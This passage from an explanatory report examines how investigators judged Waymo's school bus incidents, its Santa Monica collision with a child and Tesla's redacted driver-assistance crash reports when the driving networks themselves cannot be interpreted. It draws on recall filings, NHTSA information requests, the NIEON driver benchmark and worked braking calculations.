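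The school bus cases give Waymo's argument some support, because its engineers could name a faulty step in the software within weeks. But the structured outputs and the validation layer did not prevent the incidents, and they have not given outsiders an explanation of the later ones. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman says he would expect end-to-end learning to struggle in rare situations with special rules. He does not claim that this caused the Austin incidents, and he warns against anticipating the NTSB's analysis.

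### The cause Waymo gave for the autumn incidents

Waymo stated a cause for the autumn 2025 incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle defects and recalls.

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The features predated the release but, according to Waymo, had not previously caused this behaviour. Waymo's statement that the system "reasoned that it should proceed" is not evidence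 that a model wrote out any reasons.

Engineers could reach this conclusion without interpreting a network's weights, because the behaviour appeared after one release and they connected it to a change in that release. That is reasonable causal evidence, though Waymo's report includes no logs or test results that would let an outsider check it. The report's explanation is also limited to software functions, and does not cover why the new prediction method made a waiting car appear to be an obstruction.

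In the first event that Waymo later linked to this fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

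The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo does not say whether it also corrected the mistaken calculation that the car was in the way. The fix works only if the software first recognises that the bus's signals are active. Eight weeks after the update, the car on East Oltorf Street sent a person a question about whether they were. The answer it received was wrong, so the car may have been following the new rule correctly when it passed the bus. Neither agency has said so, but the recall report and the NTSB's sequence of events are consistent with this explanation.

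An incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September, may have had another cause. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached a bus from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then drove around its front near children who were getting off. Waymo initially said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*.

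The same visible behaviour therefore has several possible explanations, and a different repair would suit each one.

| Possible explanation | Basis | Repair that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The car could not see the signals | Waymo's early statement about Atlanta | Wait near a stopped school bus until the signals are visible |
| The software calculated that the car was in the way | Waymo's recall report on the autumn incidents | Rank staying still above clearing the way |
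| The software relied on a wrong answer from an agent | The NTSB's sequence of events for 12 January, with no cause determined | Change the question, the images the agent sees or the weight of the reply |

### Incidents after the fix

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district wrote in a letter that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. One car passed a bus while a student was still in the road (Carrier Management, 2025). Waymo rolled out the update gradually until 17 November, so some of these cars may not have had it yet. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations cited 19 incidents that the district had documented and asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

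On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, so opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update, and that NHTSA will try to determine what caused the later ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing marks the incident total as confidential.

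The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, while the period from then until the query contained roughly 35 school weeks. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from about 2.2 a week to about 0.9. These counts are invented because the real ones are confidential. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the number of cars and how often they met school buses.

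The counts also depend on monitoring. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which might reflect better driving or less monitoring.

Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. If the cars make no errors in n similar, independent encounters, the upper limit on their error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. That limit is one in 100 after 300 encounters and one in 10,000 after 30,000. Citations are also an imperfect count of errors, because somebody has to notice the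 violation and the police have to act on it.

NHTSA asked for much of the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent to Waymo a week before the recall. It asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version the vehicle was running during each incident. It also requested video of any remote assistance, with synchronised renderings of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. Waymo had to briefly explain the decision-making that led to each incident. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo also had to provide views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision.

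Such a file could show whether the car ignored active signals, missed them, or accepted a remote agent's wrong answer. NHTSA can compel a company to answer and impose civil penalties if it refuses, but the public may not see the answer. NHTSA asked similar questions in its separate investigation of Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, and the public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

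Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company's claim to have fixed a problem after earlier fixes have failed. A regulator could accept the repair without knowing the cause if the cars made few errors over enough encounters with stopped school buses. But gathering that evidence takes time, during which children are crossing in front of the cars, and a later software change could bring the fault back, as the August release had created it. Knowing the cause lets engineers test for the specific weakness before each release and tell whether a new incident comes from the old fault or from a different one that produces the same behaviour.

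### Official findings about vision-language models

No official document on the school bus incidents identifies a vision-language model as a cause. The NTSB's preliminary page, Waymo's recall report and NHTSA's letters do not mention one, and neither Reuters nor Bot Mutiny reports that the recall query does. The NTSB's two completed investigations, in Tempe and Las Vegas, concern vehicles from before companies began building such models into driving software. These documents do not cover every operator's recalls, so there could be such a finding elsewhere.

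They also cannot rule out the vision-language model as a cause in Waymo's case. The recall report attributes the autumn incidents to a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. In Waymo's published design, the decoder makes those predictions from the outputs of the sensor encoder and the vision-language model, so a bad prediction could originate in any of the three. To find out whether the vision-language model contributed, an investigator would need a record of whether it was running in the Austin cars and what it passed to the decoder before the cars moved off.

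## Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica: judging conduct without opening the model

Eleven days after the school bus incident in Austin, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo defended the car by simulating an attentive human driver in the same scene, and reported that the human would have hit her at a higher speed. The company did not explain how the car's software had made any decision. People can use a comparison like this to judge how a car behaved even if nobody can read its model, but the result depends on where the simulation starts.

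### What the NTSB has established

The collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, in daylight on a dry road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph with no one inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, moved towards the vehicle's front and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked and struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

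The child came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width before it hit her. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

The car hit her in a part of the school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Its speed was legal there, but the published figures do not show whether it had exceeded 15 mph before the boundary. A car that accelerates gently, at 1 m/s², goes from 15 to 17 mph in about 6 metres, so the Waymo could have kept to 15 mph until the boundary and still reached 17 mph before it braked. Its speed record would show whether it did this or broke the lower limit.

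The NTSB has not published an impact speed. The only figure comes from Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which states that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

The NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March. It appears not to have published a final report by early December 2026, so there is no official probable cause. In a local article, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton wrote that the agency had concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, had found no evidence of speeding, and had emphasised that the system responded within its programmed capabilities. The NTSB's page contains none of these conclusions. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reported the page accurately.

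### A simulated human in the same scene

Waymo wrote that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) introduces this model, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or distracted. Waymo acknowledges that no one drives like this all the time, and considers the model a higher standard than the average driver.

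Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain the method in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Engineers simulate the scene with Waymo's software driving, up to the point where another road user does something surprising. They then run the rest of the scene twice, once with the software in control and once with the simulated human, and compare whether each collides, at what speed, and with what risk of serious injury.

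The hardest part is deciding when the human would respond. A fixed reaction time would be simple, but Waymo argues that it makes people too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) adds that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to start the clock. NIEON therefore starts it at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. In its simplest form, the model is

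response time = b + m(T₂ − T₁)

where T₁ is the moment the surprising evidence begins and T₂ the moment it is complete. In Santa Monica, T₁ might be when the girl first became visible between the vehicles, and T₂ when it was plain that she would enter the car's path. The numbers b and m come from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road before a crash or near-crash. People mark T₁ and T₂ by hand, following set guidelines.

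The simulated human then brakes, with deceleration rising at 30 m/s³ to 8.3 m/s² over about 0.28 seconds. The engineers also simulate swerving to each side while braking, and they use the best of the three outcomes, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). This favours the simulated human, because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

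Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested the method on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts that required emergency action, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the simulated human avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and the simulated human reduced it by 84%. Waymo has also used the NIEON model as a pass mark before launching driverless service in a new area. Its software must do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios, but not in every individual scenario. The company sets a faster response time for the model in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The scenarios for San Francisco included people stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles, so Waymo had prepared for events like a child emerging between stopped cars.

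If the Waymo car and the simulated human in the Santa Monica comparison brake equally hard, the human would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of the car's 6 mph by starting to brake about 2 metres further on. At 17 mph, that is a delay of a quarter of a second, so small changes in where someone marks T₁ and T₂ could change the result considerably. Waymo's post gives neither the timings nor the calculation.

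The Robot Report notes that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo has not released video of the collision. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), safety researcher Missy Cummings says the company should release the video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB already has video from the car and a school camera.

### The competent driver in UN rules

Regulators use reference drivers too. Scanlon and colleagues point out that UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems on highways set performance requirements using a driver model with a fixed response time. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a Japanese model meant to represent a "competent" driver. The model's braking resembles NIEON's, with deceleration that rises at a constant rate up to a maximum. The main difference is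 that NIEON's response time varies with how quickly the danger develops.

An international standard for testing automated driving goes a little further. Kusano and colleagues quote its example of a possible requirement, that a system should prevent any accident preventable by a model of "a competent and careful human driver". Response times and braking rates can represent competence in an emergency. But much of what people mean by careful driving happens before an emergency, for example when someone slows down because they can't see behind a parked van.

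### Whether the car should already have been slower

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that Waymo's comparison measures the reaction to a child who has already appeared and leaves out whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before she did. He argues that a child stepping out between vehicles near a school in the morning is an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff." He told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken a different route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He accepts that models like NIEON are useful, but does not accept that they cover everything a careful driver does.

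NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB instead describes the vehicles as a queue at a stop sign. A driver passing double-parked cars outside a school has more reason to expect a child than one passing a queue, though near a school at 8:30 a.m. children could be getting out of either. Santa Monica police said in a preliminary account that the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard. That is relevant to her own conduct, but a careful driver would expect some children to cross in the wrong place.

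Waymo's own research supports the premise of the objection. Scanlon and colleagues state that the simulated human starts the conflict at the Waymo car's speed, and that the model does not cover how drivers handle occlusions, or places where something blocks the view. If the Waymo was going too fast for the street, the simulated human was too, and the comparison cannot reveal the error.

One of their simulations shows how this can matter. A driver in a real fatal crash had been travelling just below the speed limit. In the simulation, Waymo's software drove the same road at the limit, and the simulated human took over at that speed. The simulated human did not slow below the original impact speed, and faced a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver had.

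Their results also show that early caution can prevent many collisions. In simulations of 36 avoidable crashes where the Waymo had to respond to someone else's surprising action, the software prevented 20 without any emergency manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early. It prevented another 12 by emergency braking or steering. A benchmark that covers only emergency responses therefore leaves out how the software prevented most of these collisions. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest a separate reference model for avoiding conflicts.

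Some evidence also favours Waymo. The car was travelling 8 mph below the speed limit for the place where it hit her, so it does not fit Koopman's description of a robot that drives at the posted speed until it sees a danger. He concedes that outsiders do not know whether the car had adapted to the street, but he does not credit Waymo with caution the company has not claimed. That may be a sensible way to read a company's publicity, but withholding credit does not show that the car was careless.

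Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos follow the speed limit, while many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder. He is comparing the car with typical drivers, and Waymo does well on that comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that up to the end of 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas. But a low crash rate across the fleet doesn't show whether this car drove too fast past the school.

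NHTSA opened an investigation to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the children present. It is also examining whether the car obeyed posted speed limits.

### How much 2 mph could matter

A short calculation shows why the speed before the emergency deserves attention. It is an illustration and not a finding about the crash. When a car brakes at a constant rate a from an initial speed v₀, its speed v after a distance d is given by

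v² = v₀² − 2ad

Waymo's figures give the braking that was available before the car reached the girl. In units of mph squared,

2ad = 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the Waymo had just left, needs 15² = 225 to stop. That is less than 253, so with equally hard braking over the same distance, it would stop short of her. The highest speed from which it could stop is √253, or about 15.9 mph. Waymo gives the impact speed as "under 6 mph", and a lower figure would slightly increase the available braking.

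This ignores reaction time, during which a car keeps moving at its initial speed. Suppose both cars detect the girl at the same distance and take the same time t to react. The distance available is then 17t + 253/2a, and the slower car needs 15t + 225/2a. Both terms are smaller for the slower car, so it stops short for any t, and by a wider margin when t is longer. With braking of 8.3 m/s², the slower car would stop about 0.3 metres short if both reacted instantly, and about 0.8 metres short if both took half a second.

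These margins are small, and slightly weaker braking or slightly later detection by the slower car would remove them. A slower car would also have reached the gap later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. The arithmetic does not show that a careful driver would have chosen 15 mph, either.

The calculation also assumes that the slower car responds as quickly as the Waymo did. The attentive human in Waymo's comparison brakes later, so braking takes only 17² − 14² = 93 off the square of the speed before impact, instead of 253. With a reaction time of half a second and the same maximum braking, that human would have to approach at about 13 mph to stop in time. Waymo's figures are therefore compatible with two verdicts. Its car did better than an attentive human driving at 17 mph, but worse than an equally attentive one driving at 13 mph, who would not have hit her. Choosing between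 these verdicts requires deciding how fast a careful person would drive past those vehicles, which can't be determined from a model of reaction times.

### Why the car was travelling at 17 mph

Investigators can use video and measured speeds to compare the car with an agreed reference driver, without examining the neural network. This lets them judge whether the car braked well once the girl appeared and, with a suitable standard, whether it approached too fast.

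Neither comparison explains why the car was travelling at 17 mph. It may have slowed because it detected children or a blocked view. It may have been following a speed set for the school zone. Or it may still have been accelerating towards 25 mph after its turn, without adjusting for the school. A record of the speed alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

The car's planned trajectory could help distinguish these possibilities. If the plan just before the girl appeared was to speed up to 25 mph, the car was only passing through 17 mph as it accelerated. If the plan was to stay at 17 mph, the car had settled on that speed, but we still wouldn't know why.

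NHTSA has asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, whether its approach varies by location, and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children. Waymo's answers are not public. If a mapped limit set the car's speed, a rule that people can read explains that speed, and Waymo could extend the slow zone by changing the map.

If a trained network chose the speed, engineers could remove the other children and the crossing guard from the recorded scene and replay the approach. A higher planned speed would show that their presence had slowed the car, but not why it slowed only to 17 mph. If the planned speed stayed the same, the car had probably not slowed for them, even if its log listed every child on the street.

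## Tesla's driver assistance crashes: when the record is incomplete or withheld

Waymo published its own account of what its car did in the Santa Monica collision, but the public rarely gets even a company account when a crash involves Tesla's driver assistance. Tesla cars have used two such systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), and a human driver must supervise both. Tesla reports serious crashes to NHTSA but asks the agency to keep the most informative parts of the reports confidential. Tesla is also developing end-to-end models, so some of these crashes may involve computation that nobody can interpret, but outsiders usually lack the information to tell.

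### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. For driver assistance, a crash is serious enough if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The order does not cover near-misses. Companies must report within five days of learning of a crash, even if they learn of it from a news story or lawsuit. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

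NHTSA publishes most of each report. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the name or version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative (a written description of the crash). NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow and can reject them.

Tesla files about 85% of all driver assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the news site Electrek. Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The high count does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because the order does not require companies to report mileage, and Lambert believes that Tesla's systems drive more miles than any other carmaker's.

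NHTSA receives the full reports. Police officers, bereaved families and researchers see only the public version, in which these three items are redacted.

### Two cars that stopped on freeways

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that each killed a Tesla driver whose car had stopped in moving traffic. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

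Early press coverage of the Mesa crash did not mention driver assistance. Electrek linked the two by comparing Tesla's redacted reports with local news. The reports still show the city, month, vehicle type, speed before the crash and time of day, so Electrek could look for a fatal crash that matched all of these details. Few crashes in one city would, so a false match is unlikely.

*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Arizona report, in which Tesla listed the engagement status as "Verified Engaged" and the car as "Stopped" at 0 mph. The weather was listed as clear, with no unusual road conditions. Tesla also said it held data from the car's event data recorder and telematics (data the car transmits to its maker). The Florida report lists the same engagement status and speed. Tesla redacted the narrative, software version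 and operating conditions in both reports.

The order defines "Verified Engaged" to cover a system that was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and even a failed attempt to switch it on, so the term does not establish that the software stopped the car. The public part of the reports is compatible with several explanations. The driver could have braked, or an electrical fault could have stopped the car. The software could have braked for an object that was not there, or stopped because the driver did not respond to warnings, as some driver assistance systems do.

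More cases have followed. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched a redacted report to a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three further matches in November. The headlines name both systems because the version field, which would have identified the one in use, is redacted.

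### What outsiders could test with the hidden fields

The version field would probably be the most useful. If both cars that stopped in October 2025 had been running the same recent release, that release would be an obvious place to look for a fault. Waymo's engineers traced the autumn school bus incidents to a change in one release without interpreting a network. The version could also help show whether a crash involved an end-to-end model or older software with more readable parts, and so whether unreadable computation was likely to be an obstacle.

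With enough reports, researchers could also compare software releases. As with Waymo's school bus incidents, they would need to know how far cars had driven on each release, on what roads and in what weather, as well as the number of crashes.

The field on operating conditions would show whether Tesla considered the system suitable for the road it was used on. If not, investigators could ask why the car let the driver switch it on. The narrative could show whether the car had issued warnings or the driver had taken over. It would still be Tesla's own account, but others could check it against video, witnesses and damage to the vehicles.

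These fields would help outsiders determine whether a network's decision to stop was at issue, but they would not explain how the network reached it.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA can see more than the public can, and its longest-running FSD inquiry shows how much that access helps. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian.

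By 18 March 2026 the number of crashes had risen to nine, and NHTSA had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Claims Journal notes that the analysis could provide the basis for seeking a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents that the agency planned to examine.

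FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

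NHTSA first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It now describes the possible defect as a failure to detect that the system's view has degraded and to warn the driver. This version is easier to test because NHTSA can compare the time of the alert with the time a driver needs to respond, without having to explain why a network overlooked a particular car in the fog.

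At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 44 metres before braking, and braking at 8 m/s² takes another 53 metres. To stop for a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs roughly 97 metres, or 3.3 seconds of warning at the car's original speed. An alert one second before impact would come too late, whatever the reason for the delay.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Outsiders cannot check this. Tesla could run the update on the recorded images to see whether an alert would have come sooner, but an earlier alert would help only if the driver responded. Tesla's analysis also implies that the update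 would probably have made no difference in the other six crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### Crashes missing from the count

There may have been more crashes than these nine. Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. To find a relevant crash, Tesla has to know that it happened, that FSD was engaged and that visibility was poor. If nobody has labelled the poor visibility, a database search may miss the crash even though Tesla has the video.

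This differs from redaction because Tesla knows what a withheld narrative contains, but it may not know about a crash that its search missed. The remedy is better labelling and a manual review of old crashes. A court order to publish the reports would not help.

NHTSA has also questioned whether Tesla reports crashes on time. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports that Tesla may have filed late, many of them several months or more after the crash. At least one of the four crashes that prompted the visibility inquiry is on the list. The deadline runs from when Tesla learned of the crash, so a long gap is not necessarily a violation. NHTSA asked about outages in Tesla's databases and faults in the cars' communication equipment that may have kept crash reports from reaching the company.

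In a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal point to a related weakness in Tesla's published safety figures. If a crash destroys the equipment that transmits data, Tesla's automatic system receives nothing, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the figures. Data might survive in the wreck, but someone would have to recover it.

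The count also depends on how long before a crash the system must have been active. Suppose FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before the car hits it. The crash falls within the reporting order's 30-second window and the visibility inquiry's 15-second window. It would not count as an FSD crash in Tesla's safety figures, which according to the senators include only crashes where FSD was active in the five seconds before impact.

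### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each crash, it asked for the software version, the vehicle's logs, video with and without annotations, and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asked for images of the path FSD planned, including the relevant road users, and a recreation of what the driver would have seen on the car's screen.

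Other requests concern how Tesla designed and tested the warnings. NHTSA wants the internal communications behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Investigators could answer that from emails and test results, without analyzing a neural network.

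The agency also requested counts of the detection software's correct and incorrect decisions, and the threshold at which it acts. Requests for training data show that at least part of this software is a trained model, so its weights will not explain in readable form why it missed a patch of fog. Its error rates are still measurable:

share of poor-visibility scenes missed = FN / (TP + FN)

share of clear scenes wrongly flagged = FP / (FP + TN)

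TP is the number of poor-visibility scenes that the software flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of clear scenes that it flags, and TN is the number it leaves alone. If the software flags a scene when a score exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more foggy scenes but causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold cuts the misses in 1,000 foggy scenes from 100 to 40, but raises false alarms in 100,000 clear scenes from 1,000 to 5,000. Drivers might then start to ignore the alerts. A company has to choose a balance between misses and false alarms, and an investigator who has the counts can judge that choice.

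The information about one of these crashes falls into several layers:

| Information | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| City, time, speed before the crash, whether driver assistance was engaged | Anyone |
| Software version, operating conditions, narrative | Tesla and NHTSA |
| Video, logs, alert times and planned path, if Tesla kept them | Tesla, and NHTSA if it asks |
| Data that a damaged car never transmitted | Nobody, unless someone recovers them from the car |
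| How a trained network turned the images into a planned path | Nobody, in a form that gives its reasons |

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the crash data and "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have closed the inquiry or announced a recall.

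Much of what Tesla supplies will probably not be made public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated 16 December, covers data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers eight more. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one Tesla reply in the visibility inquiry's file has no public version. That reply concerned Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

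### The case for secrecy and the replies

Tesla argues that competitors could learn from its crash data, which the Washington Post sued to obtain. According to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*, Tesla's Eddie Gates stated in the lawsuit that competitors could use hardware and software versions to work out how well each version performs and how fast Tesla is improving. They might also copy its internal methods. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* adds that competitors could estimate how many crashes were linked to each system.

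Tesla's letter of 21 November 2025 about the late reports is also titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). In it, Tesla wrote that its answers would reveal what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. It asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential "in perpetuity".

US courts have largely accepted the commercial argument. The Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a ruling that let NHTSA withhold Tesla data in an earlier case. The court reasoned that releasing data can do more harm when similar information is already public, because competitors can combine the two. In the Washington Post's case, a federal judge found that versions and narratives qualify as confidential because their release would cause competitive harm. But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown harm from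 releasing the field on operating conditions, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

Markey and Blumenthal reply that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details, and that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but does not use it. Other carmakers' practice is fairly good evidence that a company can publish narratives and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that Tesla could safely disclose its software versions, because thousands of Tesla reports could reveal much more about each release than the few reports another company might file.

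Data that show which software version crashes more often are valuable to Tesla's rivals because they are informative about safety, which is also why road users would want them. Some compromise seems possible, such as publishing the version involved in each crash after a delay or letting independent researchers see it under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is hardest to justify for software that Tesla has replaced, since rivals would gain less from the data while families and courts may still need them.

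A regulator can also agree to keep its own reasoning secret. The Netherlands approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, on the grounds that it contained commercial secrets. Outside engineers therefore cannot check which tests persuaded the regulator, or whether those tests included glare and fog. The review consists of documents that people wrote and can read, so the opacity of neural networks is no reason to withhold it.

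### The accelerator pedal in Texas

A little information can be enough to attribute a crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car had Autopilot, so the software was an obvious possible cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot.

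Pedal position is a single measurement whose meaning engineers defined in advance. If the pedal was fully down and the car is designed to let the pedal override the software, the driver's command produced the acceleration, whatever path the software had planned. The NTSB did not need to know how the model reasoned to establish this.

The finding does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver might have made a mistake, had a medical emergency or misunderstood what Autopilot was doing. The finding also does not settle every legal question about an override. In the Benavides trial, a jury held Tesla partly liable even though the driver had been pressing the accelerator.

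Similarly simple signals might explain the two freeway stops. Pressure on the brake pedal would suggest that the driver stopped the car. Unanswered warnings would suggest that the software stopped the car because the driver was not responding, and a fault code could point to the power supply. Tesla has said that it holds recorder and telematics data for the Arizona crash, which may well include these signals. The network's computation would make a stop hard to explain only if the signals showed that the software had braked for something on an empty road.

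## Data recorders: what the rules store and what replaying a model would need

Tesla holds crash data that it declines to publish. After two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford helped investigators extract the data its cars had stored, but important data were still missing. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while they watch the road. The crashes led the NTSB to recommend new recording rules, but even those would not require cars to store enough data to replay a driving model's decision.

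### What two Fords recorded

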